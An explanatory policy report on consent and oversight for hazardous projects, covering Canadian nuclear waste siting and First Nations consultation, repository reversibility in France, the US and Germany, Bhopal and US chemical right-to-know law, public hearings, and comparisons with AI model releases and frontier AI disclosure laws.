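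Canadian Nuclear Laboratories wants to build a mound for up to a million cubic metres of low-level waste at Chalk River, Ontario, about a kilometre from the Ottawa River. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission approved it in January 2024. Kebaowek First Nation, an Algonquin community of about 1,100 people based in Quebec, challenged the approval. It had wanted the commission to hold some hearings in the community and to allow more than ten minutes for a presentation.

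Canada's constitution already obliges the government to consult First Nations whose rights a project may affect. How much it must do depends on how strong the claimed right is and how serious the harm would be. In a weak case it may only have to give notice and discuss objections, while in a strong one it must work with the nation to find a solution. It has to seek consent only where a nation has established title to the land, and even then it can go ahead without it if it can justify doing so in court.

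The commission applied this older law and concluded that it had no power to decide how to implement the declaration. Justice Blackhawk of the Federal Court disagreed in *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025). The judge held that the commission should have adapted its process to Kebaowek's laws and customs and aimed for mutual agreement, and ordered further consultation by 30 September 2026. But the judge also described free, prior and informed consent as "a right to a robust process", not a veto, so Kebaowek won more demanding consultation without gaining the power to refuse.

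The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that ruling on 16 October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). It held that the 2021 law provides a framework for implementing the declaration but does not put its articles into effect immediately. Until Parliament resolves the inconsistencies, the commission can follow the older law. Kebaowek had already suspended the new consultation in September, saying it had not received enough money to develop its own legal framework for giving consent. The commission denied this claim.

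In November Kebaowek appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada, according to a news digest from the law firm First Peoples Law (2026). The court would first have to agree to hear the case. It has already agreed to hear a related case from British Columbia, where an appeal court ruled that a provincial law had given the declaration immediate legal effect. The province's new government plans to repeal that law and has asked the Supreme Court to delay the hearing, according to *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case until after spring* (Powless, 2026).

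The Chalk River project has another legal problem. Persaud's *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* explains that earlier in 2026 the same appeal court ruled against the operator over a permit to build in the habitat of species at risk. The court sent the permit back to the minister for a new decision. So far, the facility's opponents have gained more from wildlife law than from the declaration.

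It is also unclear whose consent Chalk River would need, and a right to consent is hard to apply until someone has settled who holds it. Kebaowek's reserve is about 150 km away, and the facility would be outside the area to which Kebaowek claims title but inside what it considers its traditional territory. The Algonquins of Pikwakanagan, who also count the site as part of their traditional territory, have consented. The Federal Court said that the relevant rights belong to the Algonquin Nation as a whole, which has 11 recognised communities and had presented no clear common view. The regulator's staff had added to the confusion by assuming that a tribal council would coordinate the consultation for its member nations.

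### How the boundary decides the outcome

A different rule about whose agreement the NWMO needed could have changed the result without changing anyone's vote. If it had needed only a municipality's agreement, South Bruce would have remained a candidate. If it had needed the agreement of every First Nation in Treaty 3, Grassy Narrows could have blocked the Revell site, and Canada might now have no site.

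A narrow boundary makes approval more likely, partly because the voters inside it are usually the only people who receive payments. People just outside bear some of the burdens without being paid. A wide boundary makes rejection more likely, and it can let people who face little risk overrule willing hosts, as the canton of Nidwalden's voters overruled Wolfenschiessen. The principle that everyone affected should have a say supports a wide boundary, but it doesn't settle how much say each person should have.

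One solution is to give communities different powers according to how much the facility affects them. Those nearest the site could have a veto. A service town such as Dryden could have a right to a binding agreement, like the hosts of hazardous waste plants in Massachusetts. Communities on the transport routes could be consulted and get help with emergency services. Canada gives its chosen hosts something close to a veto for part of the process, but it guarantees most other affected communities only consultation.

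Who draws the boundary, and when, also matters. Germany's parliament set its criteria in advance, but in Canada the developer, the NWMO, worked out who the hosts were during the search. An independent body could have set a rule in 2010, such as requiring an agreement with any community facing significant effects before construction starts. Given the effects the NWMO itself predicted for Dryden, that rule would have required an agreement with the city.

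## Can one generation consent on behalf of later ones?

Most of the people who will live near the waste at Canada's Revell site are not born yet, so no boundary Canada drew around the site could have included them. Eurajoki's council in Finland agreed to take fuel that will also stay dangerous for many thousands of years, and nobody can ask the people who will live there then whether they consent.

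Lawmakers have tried to make up for the missing consent of later generations by leaving them some power to change the decision. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) distinguishes two forms of that power. Reversibility is the ability of later decision-makers to change or undo earlier decisions in a staged programme. Retrievability is the narrower, technical ability to remove waste after it has gone underground. Neither implies a plan to use that ability. The agency thinks a country that intends to retrieve the material later should put it in a store rather than a repository.

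### What French, American and German law keeps open

France has the most detailed rules. In a 2006 act, parliament chose deep disposal and added the principle that it be reversible for 100 years, according to the Assemblée nationale, its lower house. The government could not authorise a repository until parliament had passed a second law on reversibility, according to another Assemblée nationale document.

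That law came in July 2016. The adopted text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d'une installation de stockage* (2016), defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to carry on building and operating a repository section by section, or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. It governs Cigéo, the repository that the French waste agency, Andra, wants to build about 500 metres underground near Bure, in eastern France. The main terms are:

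- The decree that authorises Cigéo must set a minimum period of reversibility, which cannot be less than 100 years.
- Operation begins with a pilot phase. Every package must stay easy to take out, and Andra must test taking some out.
- After the pilot phase, the nuclear regulator, a national scientific commission and local governments give opinions on the results. The government then presents a bill adjusting the conditions of reversibility, and the regulator decides whether to license full operation.
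- Reviews of how reversibility is working take place at least every five years.
- Only a new law can authorise final closure.

The act therefore gives later parliaments, not later residents of Bure, the power to change course. Local governments can only offer an opinion.

Andra applied for the authorisation in January 2023. A public inquiry between May and July 2026 drew 3,166 contributions. In August the inquiry's commissioners gave a favourable opinion with two reservations (nuclear-news, *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations*, 2026). They wanted parliament to oversee the pilot phase more closely and had concerns about the reviews of reversibility. Anccli (2026), an association of French local committees that monitor nuclear sites, has been helping Andra work out what those reviews should produce and how they should inform decisions about waste. The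 government still has to issue the decree. If it does, Cigéo could take about 83,000 cubic metres of waste from 2050, at a cost of about €33 billion before tax.

Critics doubt that France can keep its promise of reversibility for a century. A parliamentary inquiry into nuclear safety said reversibility seemed possible only in the very first decades of operation, according to an extract on the website Bure en Retz. France Nature Environnement, a federation of environmental groups, called recovering the waste packages technically unthinkable.

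Other opponents argued that a century is too short. They challenged the 2016 rules before France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, in *Association Meuse nature environnement et autres* (2023). The court upheld the rules but held that when legislators allow something that could do serious and lasting damage to the environment, they must preserve later generations' freedom of choice.

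The American rule is more modest. The eCFR's *Performance objectives for the geologic repository operations area through permanent closure*, part of the regulations written for Yucca Mountain, requires a design that lets the operator start removing any or all of the waste at any time up to 50 years after the first waste goes in. Removal may take about as long as building and filling the repository did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can set a different period and can allow permanent closure before the period ends, so the rule does not guarantee that anyone will keep the tunnels open for 50 years.

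Germany's Site Selection Act (*Standortauswahlgesetz*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2017) requires that waste be retrievable, by means the operator plans in advance, for as long as the repository operates. Unplanned recovery must be possible for 500 years after the repository closes, which is 0.05% of the million years for which the site is meant to keep people safe.

### How retrieval gets harder

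None of these laws promises permanent access. The final version of the Nuclear Energy Agency's brochure, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012), includes a scale of six stages in the life of a waste package:

1. The package is in storage, before disposal.
2. It is underground in a disposal cell, which is still open.
3. Workers have backfilled or sealed the cell.
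4. They have sealed that whole zone of the repository, including the access tunnels.
5. They have closed the repository.
6. In the distant future, the package slowly degrades.

Retrieval becomes harder and more expensive along the scale, while the waste depends less on people to keep it safe. Even at the sixth stage, a determined society could dig the waste up, but it would need a new licence and somewhere safe to put the waste, and the work would expose people to radiation. Nobody usually sets money aside for this. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency explains that removing a large part of the waste generally counts as a new project, which whoever decides on it would have to fund.

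The agency also insists that regulators not count on retrieval when they judge whether a closed repository is safe. Otherwise a developer could justify a poor design by saying that someone can fix it later.

### Does keeping options open respect later people?

The ethical argument for reversibility runs roughly like this:

1. The repository will affect later people, who cannot consent to it now.
2. When people cannot consent to a decision that affects them, whoever makes it should respect their choices by keeping options open.
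3. So decisions about the repository should stay reversible.

Later generations cannot consent to a waste repository, but they cannot consent to any alternative either, including leaving the waste in ageing surface stores. Since the waste already exists, their inability to consent is a better objection to producing more than to burying what there is.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a stranger problem, using buried nuclear waste as an example. Over centuries, a country's energy policy affects who meets whom and which children are born. People injured by a leak centuries from now might never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say the risky policy made them worse off. Parfit thought the policy was wrong anyway, which seems right. If so, the reason can't just be that it went against the interests of particular people who had no say.

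The second premise is more doubtful, because keeping options open creates work and risks that fall mostly on later people. An open repository needs ventilation, pumps, repairs and guards. Water and intruders can get in through the tunnels kept open for removing the waste. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so keeping it accessible to a future government may also make it easier to steal. ESK, a commission that advises the German government on nuclear waste, notes that how long waste must stay retrievable considerably affects a repository's design and long-term safety.

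Later generations may also lose the means to act. Programmes that promise retrievability assume a future society that is able and willing to retrieve the waste. After a war or a long economic decline, a country might be neither, and it could be left with open tunnels that it cannot afford to empty or seal.

Even if nothing goes wrong at Cigéo, France's planned nuclear waste repository, later generations will have to keep making decisions about it. Officials will have to review its reversibility every five years for at least a century, and the country will have to keep training people who understand the question, many of whom will never have used electricity from the reactors that produced the waste.

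The premise also treats later people as one group. Keeping the tunnels open gives people alive in 2100 a choice about the waste. But if delay or an easily opened design makes the repository less safe, people in the year 5000 bear the risk, with hardly any practical choice of their own. It would be odd to justify giving one generation a choice at a later one's risk in the name of future generations as a whole.

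What survives is a weaker conclusion: decisions should stay reversible while there is still something to learn, and for as long as the benefit of waiting exceeds the cost. For keeping the tunnels open another ten years, the condition is roughly

pB > C + R

Here *p* is the chance that those ten years of monitoring will reveal a correctable fault, *B* is the harm that correcting it would prevent, *C* is the cost of keeping the tunnels open, and *R* is the expected harm from accidents, flooding or theft in the meantime. At first *p* may be fairly high, because engineers are still learning how the rock and the containers behave. After decades without surprises it will be much lower, while *C* and *R* will probably not have fallen. The formula leaves out any value in having a choice for its own sake, so someone who cares about that could reasonably wait longer.

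### The case for closing the repository

Supporters of closing a repository early argue that the people who used the electricity should finish disposing of the waste. The Blue Ribbon Commission also thought it wrong to leave the whole task of finding a solution to later generations. CoRWM, the committee that advised Britain in 2006 to look for willing communities, wanted disposal as soon as practicable, at a pace that kept public confidence, with no intention of retrieving the waste after closure. A sealed repository should keep working even if governments collapse and people forget it is there.

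Germany's leaking Asse II mine is a good argument for caution, because nobody had prepared to take the waste out again. A generation that seals a repository early is relying on its own safety assessment, and other people will suffer if it is wrong. Waiting also makes practical sense. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency points out that without some reversibility a project may never go ahead, and the waste may then stay in conditions that are untenable in the long term.

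Both sides expect the repository to close eventually, so they disagree mainly about how long to wait and who decides. If nobody decides, Cigéo will stay open, because closing it requires a French parliament to pass a law, and each parliament can leave that to the next. SRzG (2026), a German foundation for the rights of future generations, similarly complains that today's politicians do not want to take responsibility for choosing a site. A law could instead set a closing date and let later parliaments postpone it. They could still keep the repository open, but they would have to vote to do so.

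### What can a developer undo?

AI developers also make decisions for people in the future who have no say in them, although that future may be only a year or two away. As with a repository, the decision gets harder to undo at each stage.

A developer can cancel a planned training run and undo almost everything. It may lose money on contracts, but it can use the chips for something else.

Abandoning a paused run is nearly as easy. Training software regularly saves copies of the weights so that the run can resume after a fault, and the developer can delete these copies, though it cannot recover the time and electricity already used. If the developer pauses without deleting them, the model still exists, and late in a run the latest copy may be almost as capable as the finished model would have been.

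If the developer finishes the model and keeps it private, it can still delete the weights, provided it knows where all the copies are. It cannot recover stolen weights or make its staff forget how they built the model. If employees have used the model, the code it wrote and the advice it gave may already be part of other systems.

After a hosted release, the developer can still restrict the model or switch it off, but that does not compensate the victims of a fraud. If the model has found a flaw in widely used software, anyone who learned of the flaw from its output still knows about it. People may also have trained other models on its output. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples they had generated with one of OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, but other people already had copies of the examples and could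 still train models on them.

Withdrawal also becomes harder as people come to depend on a service. When OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

After an open-weight release, neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. The developer can stop distributing the files and offer a safer model, and a government can forbid companies to use the old one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Someone posted them publicly about a week later, and they stayed in circulation despite Meta's takedown requests. A developer may therefore lose the ability to recall a model by accident, without choosing an open-weight release.

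Sealing a repository makes the waste harder to reach but keeps it safe without anyone's help. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of them without gaining any such protection. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency observes that waste stays retrievable for so long because a repository keeps it in one place. Published weights spread to anyone who wants them, so in that respect releasing them is more like dumping waste at sea than closing a repository.

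Unlike waste, though, a model's weights are useful. Publishing them lets people keep running a model that its developer would rather withdraw, and lets outside researchers study it without the developer's permission. But people who would want the model withdrawn, including anyone harmed by a use that nobody foresaw, lose that option. Which of these effects matters more depends mostly on how much damage the model could do. If that is still unclear, there is a good case for starting with a hosted release, because a developer can publish the weights later but cannot reliably take them back. For the same reason, any public approval of an open-weight release would have to come beforehand.

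## What must people be told before their consent is informed?

Asking people before a decision achieves little if they don't know what they would be accepting. *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson, 2008) describes how, in 1976, the state planning board classified a pesticide plant in Bhopal, a city in central India, as "general industry" instead of "hazardous industry", which let it stay where it was and expand. By 1984 thousands of poor families had settled beside the plant, and in April of that year the state gave them certificates of ownership for the land under their huts.

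On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic pesticide ingredient, escaped from a storage tank. At least 2,000 people died almost immediately, and 200,000 to 300,000 were injured. The sirens that neighbours could hear stopped after a few minutes. Residents did not know what to do in a leak, and many panicked and ran. Doctors did not know what the gas was or how to treat people exposed to it, according to the Indian Council of Medical Research (2010). When asked, the company's medical officers gave them few details and played down the danger.

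Some people had known that the Bhopal plant was unsafe. Workers protested in 1982, a year of several leaks, but Chemistry World reports that the dismissal of two union representatives effectively ended their campaign. But Sriramachari (2004), in *The Bhopal gas tragedy*, notes that there was almost no research on how methyl isocyanate harms people, apart from some short-term experiments in the company's laboratories. A law can make a company tell its neighbours what it knows, but somebody has to do research to find out what it doesn't know.

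### The right-to-know act

Union Carbide, the American company that owned just over half of the company operating the Bhopal plant, also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. It spent about $5 million on safety there and declared that a similar disaster could not happen. On 11 August 1985, a tank at Institute released a cloud containing aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient. Coppock recounts in *Communicating Corporate Disaster* that the shift supervisor didn't know what had escaped and entered methyl isocyanate into a computer model of the cloud's path. The model predicted that the cloud would stay inside the plant, but it drifted over homes and a shopping center, and hospitals treated 134 people. The plant's doctor told the hospitals that aldicarb oxime was a very minor irritant. A year earlier, the company had put it in the most toxic of four categories in a memo to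 a congressional subcommittee.

In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The South Carolina Emergency Management Division's *Local Emergency Planning Committee Handbook* (2010) reprints the text, which sets up the following system:

1. Each state's governor appoints a commission, which in turn appoints a local emergency planning committee for every district. The members must include elected officials, firefighters, health workers, journalists, community groups and the companies themselves.
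2. A facility that holds more than a set amount of an "extremely hazardous substance" must notify the commission and answer the committee's questions. The committee writes an emergency plan and reviews it every year. EPA's *Emergency Planning*, a guide from the Environmental Protection Agency, lists nine required parts, including evacuation plans and methods for working out who is in the path of a release.
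3. After a large enough release that could reach people outside the site, the operator must immediately tell local and state authorities what escaped, roughly how much, what the health risks are and what precautions to take. A written follow-up comes later.
4. Every March, facilities send an inventory of their hazardous chemicals to the committee, the state and the fire department, which can also inspect the site. Any resident can ask for the inventory and must get an answer within 45 days. EPA's *EPCRA Sections 311 and 312* (2022) puts the number of chemicals covered at about 800,000.
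5. Every July, manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released the year before, if they used more than a set amount of it. The EPA publishes these figures as the Toxics Release Inventory, which now also covers mines and power plants.

Companies can keep a chemical's exact identity from the public as a trade secret, but they must give it to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient. Residents can sue a company that fails to file its reports. The Act gives them no power to refuse a plant, but a community with that power would need much the same information to use it well.

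### Did companies pollute less once they had to publish?

Reported toxic releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. They have kept falling since, and were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013 (Himmelstein, 2024, *EPA report documents decline in toxic chemical releases*).

Investors may have been part of the reason. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released the data, after accounting for general market movements. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut emissions more than others in their industry.

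These results fit the idea that investors punished polluters, who then cleaned up, but they don't prove it. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that the statistical test in the share-price studies wrongly treats each company's result as independent. The EPA published every company's figures on the same day, so any other news that day could have moved many share prices together. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices.

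Bui also matched toxic releases with detailed census records for individual oil refineries. Releases were lower at refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, and in states that had set their own targets for cutting toxics. Much of the decline therefore looks like a by-product of conventional regulation. Bui thinks disclosure most probably helped by giving state and local governments data they could use to regulate.

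The evidence on whether neighbours used the data is mixed. Bui and a colleague found no effect on house prices in Massachusetts, but a later study by Sanders found that new inventory data changed what households believed about nearby pollution. Cohen's *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001) cites a study in which releases fell further in states where more people belonged to environmental groups.

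All these studies rely on self-reported company figures. The Act lets companies estimate their releases and does not require them to measure anything new. Bui describes the data as riddled with errors and extremely difficult for the government to verify. Reported releases can fall because a company changes its estimating formula, reclassifies waste as recycling, or hands a dirty process to a supplier. In 2006, Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that some large reported reductions did not appear in the monitor readings.

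Even accurate figures may not give residents the information they need. Cohen notes that the EPA took up to 18 months to publish the figures and generally didn't indicate how dangerous each release was. Disclosure probably reduced pollution somewhat, mainly where a regulator or an organised group could act on the figures. Cohen warns that we can't assume another disclosure law will work unless we know how this one worked.

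### Keeping the worst case off the internet

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require companies to publish how bad an accident could get, which the 1986 Act had not required. By June 1999, roughly 15,000 facilities had to file plans that included a worst-case scenario. Each had to assume that its largest tank or pipe lost its contents, then estimate how far the danger would reach and how many people lived within that distance.

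The EPA planned to put the scenarios online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national list would help terrorists choose targets. Environmental groups replied that attackers could find large chemical tanks anyway, and that secrecy would remove the pressure on companies to switch to safer chemicals.

In August 1999 Congress exempted accident scenarios for hazardous plants from freedom of information requests for at least a year. Under a compromise the government settled on in 2000, anyone with identification can read the scenarios on paper in about 50 federal reading rooms and take notes, but cannot make copies. Readers can see the scenarios for plants that threaten the area where they live or work, plus ten others a month.

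That is probably enough for a resident who wants to know how far away is safe. But a researcher or journalist would struggle to compare thousands of plants this way and tell that resident whether similar ones use less dangerous chemicals. Sometimes an operator can avoid the conflict by removing the hazard. Within about two months of the September 2001 attacks, Washington's main sewage works replaced its tank cars of chlorine with a safer chemical.

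### What AI developers have to publish

California and New York have passed similar disclosure laws for frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models of all sizes and adds duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose one.

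| | What the public gets | What only officials get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | Incident reports, and regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same | Much the same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
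| EU (AI Act) | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send officials a safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, and publish summaries where these would help reduce the risk.

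The two American laws face some uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a presidential order from December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order does not itself repeal either law.

### How this compares with a chemical plant

A fire department can find out which chemicals a warehouse holds, but none of these laws gives a town a list of the models that a local data center trains or runs. Some local officials have even signed secrecy agreements about the building itself. California's public report covers a model only when its developer releases it, so the company may already be using a more capable one internally without the public knowing. State officials get summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but must keep them confidential.

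Information about hazards is also less standardised for AI than for chemicals. Chlorine is equally poisonous in every plant, so its safety data sheets are much alike. AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds for danger, which makes their reports hard to compare. Most fraud falls outside both state laws' definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

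Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must generally explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. One reason to allow this is that public data can reveal trade secrets. Cohen describes a company official who used public emissions and permit data to work out the company's own production process to within a few percentage points.

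Accident reporting is much weaker. A chemical operator has to report a large enough leak immediately, even if it hurts nobody. Under both state laws, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. The public cannot request the reports. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that California's emergency office will instead send the governor and legislature a yearly summary that does not name the companies. New York's summaries start in 2028. People deciding whether to trust a particular developer therefore can't look up its accident record.

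The frameworks must describe how the developer would respond to an incident, but nobody has to write an emergency plan for people outside the company. A local planning committee for AI would have no obvious location, since the victims of a cyberattack may live anywhere. California has also barred its cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

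Neither state law requires a developer to publish a worst-case scenario. The worst case is harder to estimate for a model than for a chlorine tank. The tank calculation uses the quantity of chlorine, the weather and a map of who lives nearby, while an estimate for a model would require guessing what millions of users might do. The security objection to publishing is also stronger for models, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon might help them build it. A developer could still publish the likely scale of the harm and leave out the method.

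The most important gap for AI is the lack of an equivalent to measured emissions that outsiders can check. De Marchi and Hamilton could identify doubtful reports because the air held independent evidence of the plants' emissions. There is no agreed unit for the harm a model causes. All three laws use computing power as a threshold, but it measures what went into building a model and only loosely indicates the model's danger. Outsiders can test a hosted model through its public service, but not the versions a company keeps for itself. They can examine an open-weight model far more thoroughly, but only after its release.

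Independent audits could partly fill this gap, but legislators dropped them from both state bills. California's bill would have required audits starting in 2030, but an analysis for the State Assembly lists them among the provisions removed to meet opponents' concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's bill also originally required outside auditors, and that the state's regulator may still add publication requirements. The EU's code asks for independent evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions. None of these arrangements provides scientists who work for the public, as New Mexico's independent evaluation group did.

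### When the developer does not know either

Disclosure would have helped at Institute because the company already had a toxicity rating for the chemical. Before a training run, a developer has nothing comparable to disclose about the model's dangerous abilities. Testing the finished model helps, but testers can miss a dangerous ability if they don't ask in the right way. So even the developer may not meet Tuler and Webler's standard of understanding, which is that the consequences turn out roughly as expected.

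People can still give informed consent to something uncertain. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug agree before anyone knows how it will affect people. The researchers tell them this, explain what animal tests have found, describe which results would stop the trial, and let them leave at any time. Before a training run, the developer could publish a forecast of the model's abilities, the accuracy of its earlier forecasts, the tests it plans, and the results that would make it stop. The safety frameworks cover some of the tests and thresholds, but none of the three laws requires a public forecast for a particular model before training starts. If developers published such forecasts, outsiders could compare them with how the models later performed.

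Consent on these terms could cover only the training run. Tests after training will reveal things nobody knew when people consented, so the developer would have to ask them again before releasing the model. California's law lets a developer publish its risk summaries on the day of release, which leaves no time for a second decision.

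## What do public hearings achieve, and have they ever governed research or releases?

Once people have information about a project, officials usually ask for their views at a public hearing, which can be either a comment session or a licensing hearing. At a comment session, anyone can speak for a few minutes, and officials decide afterwards. Written comments on an environmental review work similarly. At a licensing hearing, a panel of judges admits certain people as parties, takes evidence from them and rules on their objections.

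### Becoming a party to a nuclear licensing case

American nuclear licensing uses both procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets members of the public send written comments, attend its meetings, make a short statement at a hearing, or join the hearing as a party. Only parties can challenge an application with evidence. Under the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, which govern these hearings, someone who wants to be a party must have:

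- Standing, which means that the licence could harm an interest of theirs and that the hearing could prevent the harm. For a power reactor, the NRC generally presumes this of anyone who lives within about 50 miles.
- At least one admissible "contention", which is a specific claim that something in the application is wrong. It needs support from facts or an expert, and it must matter to whether the NRC can grant the licence.

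A state, county or tribe whose land would hold the facility has standing automatically, but it still needs a contention, and not wanting a reactor nearby doesn't qualify as one. People who are not parties can make statements, but these do not count as evidence.

A licensing board usually has three judges, one of them a lawyer and the others technical experts. They can order witnesses to appear. Since 2004 the judges have asked most of the questions themselves, often ones the parties suggest, though in the most formal cases the parties cross-examine each other's witnesses. The board can refuse a licence or attach conditions, but the NRC's commissioners can overturn its decision.

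Utah used this procedure against the Skull Valley Band's storage project, arguing that fighter jets from a nearby air base might crash into the casks of spent fuel. In 2003 the board agreed that a crash was too likely and blocked the licence. The company then analysed whether a crash would actually break a cask open, and in 2005 the board ruled in its favour by two to one. Utah did not stop the licence in the end, but it made the company study a hazard it had not properly dealt with, which a three-minute public comment would probably not have done.

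Few residents could afford the lawyers and experts needed for a licensing case like Yucca Mountain's. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2009), issued by three boards, settled only who could take part in that case and what they could argue. It admitted nearly 300 contentions, most of them from Nevada, which had a state budget to draw on.

### Who speaks at a comment session?

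A comment session is far easier to join, but most people still don't attend. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) used the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017 to identify everyone who spoke about proposals for more than one unit of housing. They matched 83% of the 3,123 speakers to the voter register.

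The speakers were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other registered voters. Women made up 43% of speakers but 51% of voters. Speakers also voted almost twice as often. In the town of Arlington, where the researchers could check property records, renters were 39% of residents but 22% of speakers.

Of the comments at the meetings, 63% opposed the proposed housing and 14.6% supported it. In a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places had chosen to keep a state law that promotes affordable housing. The two figures measure different things, since someone can support affordable housing and still object to a particular building. But an official who relied on the meetings would have had a badly distorted idea of what voters wanted.

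Having more women and younger people speak might not fix this, because neither age nor sex predicted whether a speaker opposed the housing. Einstein and colleagues think the opposition arises because the burdens of new housing are concentrated on neighbours, while the benefits are spread thinly and go partly to people who don't live in the town yet. Hazardous facilities have the same pattern, so their hearings probably attract opponents too.

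*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) found a similar skew in 115 Californian cities. About one registered voter in a thousand speaks at a council meeting in a given year. Some 62% of speakers were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46% of other registered voters. When cities stopped letting people take part by video or phone, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. Making meetings easier to join may therefore add speakers without making them more representative.

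Unrepresentative speakers can still raise other people's concerns. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026), a small study of 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle, found that 49% thought speakers at council meetings advocated for issues the residents cared about, rising to 62% after they had read some of the comments. Speakers also know things that officials may not. Almost 15% of the opposing comments in the Boston study mentioned flooding, and many named a street or basement that already flooded. Comment sessions are quite a good way to find such problems, but they measure a community's consent poorly.

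### When participation improves a decision

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that public participation, when done well, improves both the quality and the legitimacy of environmental decisions (Dietz and Stern, 2008, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*). FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* also quotes the council's warning that "in some circumstances, participation has done more harm than good", and that agencies have sometimes used it to divert people from open dissent.

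The council recommended that agencies be clear about the purpose, commit to using what they hear, fund the work properly and consult the public at the right time. It also called for independent review of the official analysis and a chance to revisit conclusions when new information arrives.

Hearings did badly in the largest comparison the council considered. The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of the same report, describes a study by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford that rated 239 cases. Fewer than a quarter of the processes based on public meetings and hearings were highly successful, compared with more than 90% of negotiations and mediations. But negotiators sometimes reached agreement by leaving people out or ignoring difficult issues, which makes a process look better to the people in it. The council also found that participants in negotiated rule-making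 were happier with the rules, but just as many cases ended in litigation.

Much of this evidence comes from asking participants how satisfied they were, which can be misleading. In one experiment, Joseph Arvai told 378 people about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator in space. Some read that experts had made the decision, and others read that the public had taken an active part. Those who read about public involvement supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. So an agency could gain support just by saying it had consulted people, which is a reason to check what the consultation changed.

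### Can officials ask sooner?

Critics often complain that hearings come too late. Wu, Han and Ren write in *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) that data center developers usually hear from residents only after making major commitments. This is an old pattern known as Decide-Announce-Defend.

In June 2026, the NRC moved the hearing it must hold on every new reactor, even if nobody objects, from near the end of its review to the early stages. An early hearing can influence more of the review, but NRC staff will have finished less of the analysis that people might want to question. Holding one hearing early and another near the end would avoid that trade-off.

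The NRC also wants to speed up the cases that opponents bring. In March 2026 it proposed *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the proposal would change the deadlines significantly but hardly change the tests for becoming a party. Shorter deadlines would be hardest on groups that still have to find an expert.

Wu and colleagues suggest a much cheaper way to get early opinions: polling simulated residents. They generated 1,000 imaginary people with the demographic profile of Taylor County, Texas, and had a language model answer 13 questions about a hypothetical data center as each person. They did the same for Loudoun County, Virginia, and repeated the Texas poll with two other models. The whole exercise cost about $36.

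With OpenAI's GPT-5, 44% of the simulated Texans favoured the project, 54% were neutral and 97% worried about the environment. The answers depended heavily on the model. Only 20% of the residents simulated by GPT-5 expected positive economic effects, compared with 91% of those simulated by Alibaba's Qwen. About 40% of GPT-5's simulated residents distrusted the government's oversight, while almost none of Qwen's did. Both models were simulating the same population, the residents of Taylor County, so at least one of these polls must be badly wrong.

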